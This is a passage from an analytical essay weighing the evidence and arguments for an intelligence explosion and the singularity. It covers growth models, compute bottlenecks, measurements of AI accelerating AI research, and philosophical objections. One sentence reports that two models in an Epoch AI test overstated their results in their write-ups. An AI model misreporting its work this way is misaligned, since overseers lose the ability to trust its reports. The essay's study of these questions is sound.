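and growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. Ideas can keep getting harder to find, as long as the supply of labour grows fast enough to make up for it. Ord points out that this would be an explosion of efficiency and not of intelligence, since the researchers become more numerous and no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because they could also work on making themselves cleverer.

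By this standard, the history of chips supports the explosion more than it counts against it. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over the same 43 years in which research effort rose eighteenfold, so returns diminished less steeply than the rise in effort alone suggests. If machines running on those chips had done the research, their labour would have grown three-million-fold when it needed to grow only eighteenfold. In Jones's equation, β is about a fifth of λ.

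Thorstad concludes from the eighteenfold figure that recalcitrance has been rising, and so Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth. But that figure measures the effort per doubling, while Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit added. The effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's stronger point is that intelligence may not rise in step with transistors, which doesn't depend on the eighteenfold figure.

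The calculation leaves a lot out. Chip research needs laboratories and factories as well as thought, and a new factory takes years to build no matter how many researchers need it. Multiplying research labour by three million would also duplicate far more work than multiplying it by eighteen. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), Ramez Naam doubts that large swarms of AI agents would bring dramatic gains. β may also be much higher for AI software than for chips. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but the chip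 figures show that the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The AI researcher François Chollet takes the objection further in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), arguing that science advances only linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. He writes that physics did not become fifty times better between 1940 and 1990. To explain why, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline. He then assumes the same decline for an AI that researches itself, and under that assumption its progress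 dwindles to nothing.

But the figures don't decline exponentially. The second researcher achieves 39 per cent as much as the first, while the third achieves 79 per cent as much as the second. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, each within about 2 per cent of 801 times the square root of the number of researchers. Chollet's assumptions imply this pattern until researchers have achieved roughly two-thirds of the field's total possible impact. Quadrupling the effort therefore about doubles the results, and if effort grows exponentially, progress is exponential at half the rate rather than linear.

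Chollet's main conclusion partly survives the correction. If an AI's research effort grew in proportion to what it had already discovered, a square-root law would give linear progress until the field began to run out. That is slower than an explosion but faster than the stagnation he predicts. If its effort grew with the square of what it had discovered, progress would be exponential. Chollet accepts that a large enough supply of big discoveries could allow exponential progress for a while, and that new paradigms open new fields, though he expects the paradigms to follow the same law. His model illustrates that a finite field runs out, but it can't show how large the field of AI is.

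### Bottlenecks

Even if there are plenty of ideas, one slow step can hold up the rest. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, so the whole process can become only ten times as fast. Experiments are the most likely slow step in AI research, because each one needs computing power and the supply of chips is limited. A tenfold limit rules out an unlimited explosion but still allows a decade of progress in a year. Researchers who are short of one resource also usually look for ways to use less of it.

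How far extra labour can make up for limited computing depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing start out equally important and computing then stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double research output. With 0.7, the limit is about fivefold, and with 0.9, about 500-fold. At 1 or above, there is no limit. So computing can be a bottleneck and still allow enormous acceleration.

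Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, computing and labour are substitutes, so more labour can make up for scarce computing. Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and it finds that computing and labour are complements, so scarce computing holds research back. The dataset is too small to show which model is right, and whether an explosion could come from software alone depends largely on the answer.

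More recent evidence counts against the tightest bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson notes that AI labour seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without a shortage of computing power. With an elasticity of 0.5, a doubling would have required unlimited labour. Davidson still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the objection. Some improved methods may also work only in very large models, and nobody can discover those methods without the computing power to train such models.

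No amount of research can remove the bottleneck of physical limits. The best transistors are about ten atoms across, according to Thorstad, and packing in more of them makes chips harder to cool and factories costlier to build. But these limits apply to chips, and much of AI's progress comes from better methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if better methods account for most of the gains, finding them may still depend on experiments that need computing.

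*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews the philosophical criticism and concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that AI systems improving AI could credibly bring changes that matter for safety in a short time. This seems right. Ideas getting harder to find, bottlenecks and physical limits are strong objections to growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker objections to a few years of progress several times faster than before.

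### AI research by AI so far

AI already does a large part of the work at the companies that build it. In September 2026, 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, warned in a joint paper that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Jeong (2026) gives some of the paper's figures for Anthropic in the Korean article *The Era of AI Developing AI*. AI wrote less than 10 per cent of the code that the company's developers approved in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development tasks that AI completed with only human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

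A task that AI completes doesn't necessarily make AI better. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded to such figures from Anthropic in a September 2026 note. He distinguishes delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, speeding up progress and setting off an explosion, and argues that none of these implies the next. He cites software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release products somewhat faster, but he finds it unclear whether users are better off. He expects that even if AI did every task people can specify, people would remain a bottleneck for the hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

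METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

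The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence that METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't check how the team arrived at 80 per cent. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among its central conclusions that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

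AI models have done less well in tests of whether they can invent new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

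In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Narayanan, whose team ran the study, sees limitations in creativity and judgment but thinks AI might overcome them soon.

These results are compatible with METR's. If people keep choosing the ideas while AI writes the code and runs the experiments, research can go twice as fast even though AI alone would produce little of value. But this speed-up has a limit because, as in Aghion's example, once AI does its part almost instantly, the pace depends on how long people take to do theirs. To go faster, AI would have to take over choosing the ideas, which it did poorly in the results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues.

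The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this to happen soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, he says, researchers can check the results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027.

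The comparison with mathematics is suggestive, but results in AI research are harder to check. A computer can check a proof step by step, whereas testing a training method requires training a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Practising AI research is therefore slower and more expensive than practising mathematics, although its results are still easier to check than those of most sciences.

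Others have also moved their forecasts earlier. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Davidson expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but is only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards. How fast AI improves at research is evidence about when it will take over that work, but whether an explosion follows depends on what the additional research produces. Patel and Davidson both cite METR's assessment, so their changes of mind should not count as separate evidence.

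### How strong is the loop?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates from the available data that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He also argues that AI can so far automate only short stretches of research, that progress takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be needed merely to keep up the present pace. He still expects progress to remain incredibly rapid by the standards of almost any other technology.

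To compare his estimate with METR's, consider a simple model in which each percentage point of growth in AI's abilities leads, through better research, to another g points. Those lead to g² more, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − g) times the original growth, so the loop amplifies progress that comes from other inputs. If g is 1 or more, progress can sustain itself without any growth in those inputs.

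| Estimate | Speed-up from AI | Implied g |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, loop 10 times too weak | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Naam, loop 5 times too weak | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| METR, with other companies' models | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| METR, central estimate | 1.80 | 0.44 |

METR's rows count only the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. The estimates from Naam and METR differ less than one would expect from the debate between optimists and sceptics, and in both, g is below 1, so the loop cannot yet sustain itself. But the model assumes that the loop has had time to settle. If the feedback strengthened only in the past year, its full effect would not have shown up yet, and g would be higher than the table implies. The value of g would also rise as AI took over more of the research, so it may not stay below 1.

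One of Naam's arguments has already weakened. In September he saw no sign of acceleration, but six weeks later METR estimated a doubling, though the low end of its range, a factor of 1.1, would be hard to notice. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing so too.

Smith doubts that the answer matters much. In the introduction to Naam's essay, he says that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will look godlike by 2040, whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. His own essay suggests that the explosion may be the wrong way to frame AI safety. His argument is strong about where AI will end up, since extrapolated growth can reach the same level as an explosion, only later. It is weaker about the years in between, because people can watch each generation of AI and correct their mistakes if they have until 2040, but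 would have very few chances to do so by 2027.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), also distinguish AI's abilities from their effects. They expect rapid improvement to continue and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

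Even a real intelligence explosion might transform society slowly if hospitals, courts and companies still took years to change how they work. This argument is most convincing for technology that people have to adopt. It applies less to AI research itself, where the developer is also the user and can adopt a better model without anyone else's permission.

### Telling a loop from a larger budget

The faster doubling of time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues found could come from AI doing research, from companies spending more, or from both. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold intended to separate these causes. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Overall progress must be, or soon become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also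 plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July. But a tool that doubled the pace of research once and never again would meet both parts of the threshold Cotra describes, so meeting it would show that AI has sped up research but not that research will keep accelerating.

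Revenue complicates the test because it also creates a feedback loop. AI companies spend it on more computing, which produces better models and more revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd puts the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. But this loop depends on customers' spending, which can't outgrow the economy for long.

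The industry's revenue growth rate can also rise while each company's stays constant. By Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If both continue at those rates, their combined growth will rise towards tenfold a year as Anthropic's share of the total increases.

Better evidence would come from measuring progress while other inputs stay fixed. A company could randomly assign some research teams to an older model for a few months and compare their results with those of teams that have the newer model and equal staff and computing. This would measure how much the newer model adds, which employees can only guess at in surveys. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the advantage is growing. If it is, other explanations, such as a new training method that happened to work well, become less likely.

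The best test would come when spending stops growing, whether because chips run short or because investors lose patience. If the acceleration depends on rising inputs, each doubling of AI's abilities will then take longer than the last. If the loop of AI improving AI research can sustain itself, the doublings will keep coming at least as fast with the same number of chips and people.

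## Whether a singularity is the wrong kind of thing to read off a curve

According to one objection, reading a singularity off a growth curve is a category error, whatever the curve looks like. The objection is about what kind of thing a singularity is supposed to be, so measurements of how fast AI is improving and what drives the improvement can't answer it.

### Looking for the university

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined "category mistake" for treating something as if it belonged to one logical type when it belongs to another. In *Descartes' myth*, Ryle (1949) imagines a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, and asks where the university is. The visitor expects one more building, but "the university" is a name for the way these places work together.

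Ryle thought that even people who use a concept competently every day can make this mistake when they think about it in the abstract. John Doe can be a friend or a stranger to Richard Roe, but he can't be either to the Average Taxpayer. Someone who takes the Average Taxpayer for a fellow citizen will think of him as a ghost who is "everywhere yet nowhere". Ryle was mainly arguing against the idea that the mind is a separate thing inside the body.

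Applied to the singularity, the objection is that a growth rate and a singularity are different kinds of thing. A growth rate is a property of a measured quantity, such as computing power per dollar, and has a value at every date. A singularity, as most proponents use the word, is an event in history or a boundary between two eras, with causes and consequences. A growth rate does not become an event, however high it gets. On this view, someone who expects to find the singularity by following the curve upwards makes the same mistake as the visitor who expects the university to be one more building.

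Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If he had chosen a million times instead, his own formula for computing power per dollar would have moved the date to about 2038. Nothing on the curve sets either year apart from the years around it. Kurzweil could reply that the singularity is the whole steep stretch of the curve, as the university is all the colleges together. That would avoid the error of looking for a separate event on the curve, but the singularity would then be a name for the advances rather than a result of them.

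The objection doesn't rule out every inference from a quantity to an event, though. If a river's level is a metre below the top of its bank and rising by ten centimetres an hour, the people living beside it can expect a flood in ten hours. That inference depends on the height of the bank, which no record of past water levels contains. An argument for a singularity likewise needs a level that matters and a reason to expect something to happen there, and neither comes from the curve.

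### Literal, metaphorical or meaningless

The philosopher Melvin Chen attacks the concept more broadly in *A Trilemma for the Singularitarian* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2023). By singularitarians he means people who believe that a technological singularity will probably happen soon, and that humanity should act to make it beneficial or at least harmless. Chen argues that the word "singularity" must be literal, metaphorical or nonsensical, and that each option is a problem for them. If it is literal, the singularity is an artefact of the formula; if it is metaphorical, it goes beyond what the data can establish; and if it is nonsensical, so are both of their beliefs. He concludes that people should drop the concept.

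One of Chen's examples of a literal singularity is water going down a drain. Its speed is roughly c/r, where r is the distance from the centre and c depends on how fast the water was turning before someone pulled the plug. At the centre the formula gives infinite speed, which no water ever reaches. Chen infers that a literal technological singularity would probably exist only in theory too.

He is right about the infinity, but the bath still has a whirlpool. By the same formula, water moving at 1 centimetre a second 30 centimetres from the centre will be moving at 30 centimetres a second 1 centimetre from it, and real whirlpools speed up in roughly this way. An infinity in a formula can therefore mark a place where something finite but dramatic happens.

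Chalmers argues that AI could come close enough to a singularity to matter without becoming infinitely fast or intelligent. Chen replies that if Chalmers means "singularity" literally, he has to admit that it will never happen, and if he doesn't, he has fallen back on a metaphor.

This answer is weak. "Within four years of matching people, machines will think a million times as fast" is a literal statement about a finite quantity. It requires only the first twenty doublings of the speed explosion, and it is true or false whatever we call it. Thorstad also treats the singularity hypothesis as a literal claim, that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He then argues that the evidence for it is poor, which he could not do if the claim were a figure of speech. Many scientific terms began as metaphors but still refer to things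 we can measure, as when astronomers estimate the mass of a black hole.

Chen argues against the metaphorical reading by claiming that the data on technology fit a logistic curve as well as an exponential one. They often do, but this is an ordinary empirical problem, not a fault in the concept. Later data do distinguish the two curves, even though early data rarely can, and two forecasts must both be meaningful if measurements can decide between them.

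Chen goes further and calls the singularitarian forecast "probably downright false". Data that fit both curves equally well can't support that verdict, so he relies on what he calls the natural law of logistic growth. A species multiplies until it fills its niche, and he thinks exempting technology from the same law would be unjustified. But the law doesn't determine how high the ceiling is, and a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would allow the few more decades of acceleration that the argument from acceleration requires. When later data depart from a logistic fit, Chen doesn't count this as evidence against the law. He blames the fitting program, the forecaster's choices or the quality of the data.

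He finds further support in the "slowdown hypothesis" of Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, who measure how far AI is from general intelligence by its performance on a list of mental processes. The list gets longer as researchers discover more processes that intelligence requires, so AI can improve at everything on it and still be no closer to completing it. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of when AI will match people at everything. It is not evidence that machines are improving more slowly, because a longer list only increases how much they have left to master.

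Chen offers little independent argument that the concept is nonsense. He presents that reading as the last resort for someone who has given up on the other two, and adds that a belief containing a nonsensical term would be unfalsifiable and therefore pseudoscience. But he has already tested the metaphorical reading against growth data, which he could not have done if it had no meaning.

Proving that talk of a singularity involves a category mistake would not show that it is meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, philosophers have no agreed definition of a category mistake, and they disagree about what is wrong with a sentence like "The number two is blue". Ryle thought such sentences meaningless, and in the 1940s and 1950s most philosophers agreed with him. Arthur Prior complained in 1954 that anyone who considered them merely false was treated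 as a heretic. W. V. Quine dismissed the majority view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If Prior and Quine were right, a singularitarian who made a category mistake would be saying something meaningful but false.

Dropping the word "singularity" would also change less than Chen implies. He accepts that machines could exceed human intelligence without a singularity, and that society could still plan for the effects of AI. His advice is therefore mainly about vocabulary. It is good advice when people use the word for several claims at once, but we would still have to assess each claim.

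### Can people predict minds greater than their own?

Vinge's prediction horizon avoids much of this criticism because it doesn't require anything to become infinite. He defended it in 1998, in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

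In his replies, Vinge says that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" is that it suggests something goes to infinity, which he never meant. He meant a point where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. Elias, in an essay on the term, objects that scientists discard models all the time, because a model predicted badly or someone found a simpler or more accurate one. Having to replace a model falls far short of a singularity. To show that there is a horizon, Vinge needs the stronger claim that no model people could build would work.

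His reason is that people can't understand minds much greater than their own, any more than an insect can understand a person. Finney (1998), a participant in the email debate, found that this comparison partly supports the opposite conclusion. Insects have no theory of human society, but their instincts amount to a simple model of the world that includes people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sensible because some people try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people for thousands of years. At the level of detail that matters to an insect, its model of human behaviour works quite well. People might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

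The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess to clarify the distinction in later essays. Nobody can predict each move of a program that plays much better than they do, because anyone who could would play just as well. But everyone can predict that the program will win. Greater intelligence makes a mind's methods harder to predict, but it can make the result easier to predict if people know the mind's goal.

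Several of Hanson's commentators thought that the future would remain partly predictable for this kind of reason. Finney mentions Hanson's own arguments from selection. If many superhuman minds compete, those that gain resources and copy themselves will outnumber the rest, however clever they all are. Nick Bostrom expected economic reasoning to apply to such competitors too, and thought one could predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also pointed out that if nobody can know anything about what follows the singularity, as Vinge's view implies, nobody has a reason to steer towards one version of it rather than another.

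But selection constrains the outcome only if there is real competition, and Bostrom suspected that there might be none. If a single system dominated, its goals would determine the outcome. Bostrom thought that people could work out those goals in advance, because a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. That exception is large, because the developers of an AI system may not know what goals their training has given it, whereas in chess everyone knows the goal. The outcome would then be hard to predict because the system's goals were uncertain, not simply because it was more intelligent than people.

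Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" on the other side, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found it increasingly plausible that a superhuman mind might be fairly imaginable, with a conscious part no deeper than a person's and extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He still found a milder claim very credible, namely that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress.

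The milder claim is reasonable, but it describes a difference of degree rather than a boundary. Hanson had hoped to debate a precise thesis but gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson had also complained that the word "unknowable" stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge replied that if the transition were slow enough for people to influence, such thinking would be "a matter of life and death".

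### A horizon that moves

Michael Lorrey, another participant in the email debate, argued that nobody will ever reach the singularity because it is the limit of what a person can foresee, which moves forward as the person does. Technology that brings the future closer would also make people more intelligent, so they would see further. He wrote that some people already found the internet civilisation of 1998 superhumanly incomprehensible, yet those who lived in it thought of themselves as ordinary humans.

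Vinge partly agreed, and said that someone who became greater than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a person and a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish. "Horizon" also suggests that whoever goes through the change remains the same individual. Vinge compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, and it seems odd to say that the embryo has merely seen further.

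If Lorrey is right, a prediction horizon is a relation between an observer and the future, and treating it as an event would be a category error. It can still be real and measurable. Suppose forecasters can predict across a fixed amount of change, equal to ten years at today's pace. If change became ten times as fast, they could predict only one year ahead, and at a hundred times, about five weeks. The horizon would be much closer, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning a power station or a pension, but there would be no date on which forecasters reached it.

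An event does reappear for observers who stay the same. A person who refuses every enhancement while other minds rapidly improve may one day find that even patient explanations of current affairs no longer make sense. That day would come earlier for some people than for others, and probably at different times for physics, finance and politics. The result would be a gradual loss of understanding across many people, with no single date.

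### Smooth causes and abrupt effects

Hanson has since proposed a sense of "singularity" that does apply to past events. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he uses it for "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and very rapid change, and so counts farming and industry as earlier cases. Chen compares this to Humpty Dumpty telling Alice that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean, and suggests that Hanson use the longer phrase instead.

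Hanson's definition of a singularity as a departure from a trend is not a category error, though the longer phrase would be clearer. Such a departure is a feature of the curve itself, and economists can date it from the data once it has happened. But they can't predict it from the trend. Anyone who expects another departure has to argue either from something that would cause it or from the timing of past ones, and Hanson's growth data contain only two.

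A steady trend can cause an abrupt change when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a freezer cools water at a steady rate from 20 °C to 0 °C. The water hardly changes until it reaches 0 °C, when it starts to freeze. A temperature record that stops at 1 °C contains no sign of this. Someone could use the record to predict when ice will appear, but only if they already knew the freezing point of water.

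How abrupt the change looks also depends on what it is plotted against. Freezing happens at a single point on a temperature axis, but it is slow when plotted against time, because the litre needs about another eighty minutes to freeze completely at the same rate of heat removal. A threshold in what AI can do might be just as sharp in theory and still take society years to pass through.

The loop in which AI improves AI research has such a threshold, where the feedback is strong enough that the loop can sustain itself. The feedback can strengthen smoothly past this threshold, but research depends on growing budgets only below it.

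Finney suggested a different threshold in the email debate. Hanson had observed that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without speeding up progress much. Finney replied that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. If thinking by people stays constant, thinking by computers doubles every two years, and the two add up, the total grows by 0.4 per cent a year when computers supply 1 per cent of it, 21 per cent when they supply half, and 41 per cent when they supply 99 per cent. The computers' share takes about 26 years to rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

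This bend marks the point where computers overtake people, and unlike the apparent knee of an exponential, changing the chart's scale doesn't move it. So two smooth trends can produce a real turning point, though not a literal singularity. The weak part of the model is its assumption that computation and human thought are interchangeable. Hanson also noted that even if computing power came to dominate the economy, growth might settle at one doubling every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

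Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, tries to describe the singularity as both a threshold and a continuation of the accelerating rise in complexity that began with the evolution of life. In his account, complexity rises as existing parts keep combining into more capable ones. He treats infinity as an idealisation of a critical threshold, similar to a phase transition such as freezing. He defines the singularity as major breakthroughs coming so quickly that they transform the human condition within a single lifetime.

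A continued trend has no threshold of its own, so Erden has to explain what changes at the critical point. Defining the singularity as a transformation within a lifetime is not enough, because Nordmann's grandmother arguably lived through such a transformation between the 1880s and the 1960s. Erden does propose a mechanism. He argues that today's neural networks erase old knowledge when they learn something new, and that AI able to accumulate knowledge without this loss could keep building on its own discoveries. That ability could serve as a threshold, because researchers can test whether a system has it.

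Erden also claimed that current methods have no potential for this kind of recursive improvement. METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic is evidence against so strong a claim. AI systems can evidently help improve their successors even if no single system keeps learning throughout its life, because knowledge passes from one generation to the next through the researchers and the code.

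### Has it already begun?

Some writers now place the singularity in the present. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He admitted that daily life had changed much less than one might expect. He also described progress as one smooth curve, which always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

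If the curve is smooth, nothing on it marks the start of a takeoff. The event horizon metaphor makes the claim that a takeoff has started even harder to check. In general relativity, a person falling into a large enough black hole notices nothing special when crossing the event horizon but can't return. If passing the singularity's horizon is like that, an ordinary year is no evidence that it hasn't happened. Altman did make some checkable forecasts, including that AI systems capable of novel insights would arrive in 2026. That forecast came true, but anyone could have made it by extending the existing trend.

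Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, bases a similar claim on six days in November 2026. In that time, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Within five hours of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation. A physicist published a proposal about quantum gravity after months of work with an OpenAI model, and a historian took 22 minutes with the same model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Bauschard considers the speed of improvement more important than any single result. In August, Claude had improved only a partial result about the Riemann hypothesis, and three months later it had helped prove the hypothesis itself.

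Bauschard infers from events like these that AI produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. He writes that this loop "is what the word Singularity was always about". That is historically inaccurate, since Ulam's sentence about von Neumann doesn't mention thinking machines, and Good called his loop an intelligence explosion.

The evidence for the first half of the loop is excellent, but the examples are weaker evidence for the second half. The most relevant is OpenAI's proof, in October, of a better bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply large grids of numbers, which is what AI models spend most of their time doing. For two n-by-n grids, that number grows no faster than about n^2.25, where the previous record was about n^2.37. Earlier record-setting methods were useless in practice, because they were faster than ordinary ones only for grids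 too large for any computer. The new bound is a real discovery, but it doesn't by itself make the next model cheaper to train.

Loops of this kind existed long before November 2026. In the 1998 email debate, Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and probably could not have built the current ones otherwise. He saw no reason why this should make growth explosive rather than exponential. So whether a singularity has begun depends on the loop's strength, not just its existence, and the available estimates suggest that the current loop can't yet sustain itself.

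Claims that the singularity has already happened are just as old. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference dated it to several centuries earlier. Sullivan argued in 1998 that it had already happened, because companies and markets are superhuman intelligences that produce things no one person fully understands, such as the Boeing 747. Elias argues that technology may have been outside human control for decades, because individuals don't control society and society doesn't control its own inventions. With definitions this loose, almost any period since the invention of writing could count as a singularity.

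Vinge made his version easier to test by listing symptoms. He thought that if a singularity never happened, the most likely reason would be that people had failed to manage complicated software, whose effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Continuing disasters in large computer projects would be a sign of this. Signs of an approaching singularity would include lasting technological unemployment, research organisations no longer short of scientists and engineers, and powerful systems that behaved more like animals than like conventional programs. He expected to see such systems within ten or fifteen years.

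The last of these signs has clearly appeared. Engineers train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and the same network can respond differently to the same request. The 1998 forecast was impressive, and its success is evidence against the future in which software never gets past conventional engineering. It is weak evidence of a break, because neural networks would also have spread if AI had improved steadily and then levelled off.

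More precise claims are easier to refute. Elias proposes replacing the singularity with the moment when technology can maintain and improve itself without people. That moment has not arrived, because if everyone vanished tomorrow, factories would stop, data centres would rust and driverless taxis would run out of charge. A departure in Hanson's sense, on the scale of the earlier ones, would make world output double within weeks or months, but output still grows by only a few per cent a year. Altman's gentle singularity is compatible with all of this. To test whether it has begun, he would need to predict something that should happen soon if he is right but not if AI kept improving along its present curve.

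## Whether more computation amounts to transcendence

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil describes humanity as changing from animals with biological brains into "transcendent beings" whose minds have outgrown their genes. Most of his evidence concerns the price of computing, so his argument is open to a second form of the category error charge. Computing and thinking may differ in kind, in which case no amount of computing would produce thinking.

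### From calculations per second to a new kind of being

Kurzweil's route to transcendence has changed little since 2001. It has five steps:

1. A human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second.
2. Computers will match that figure, first at great expense and then cheaply.
3. By scanning the brain in detail, researchers will learn how it works and reproduce its abilities in machines.
4. People will merge with those machines through devices in their brains.
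5. Most thinking will then be nonbiological, but the civilisation that does it will still be human.

Kurzweil's argument starts with an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity. In his 2001 essay, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he used 10^16 for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does. Copying a particular person would take more, because the simulation would have to follow individual neurons. He allowed about 1,000 calculations per signal across a connection, which raises the total to 10^19. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, he gives these two figures as the human brain's range and asks how such a brain could imagine the thoughts of a civilisation with 10^60 calculations per second in 2099.

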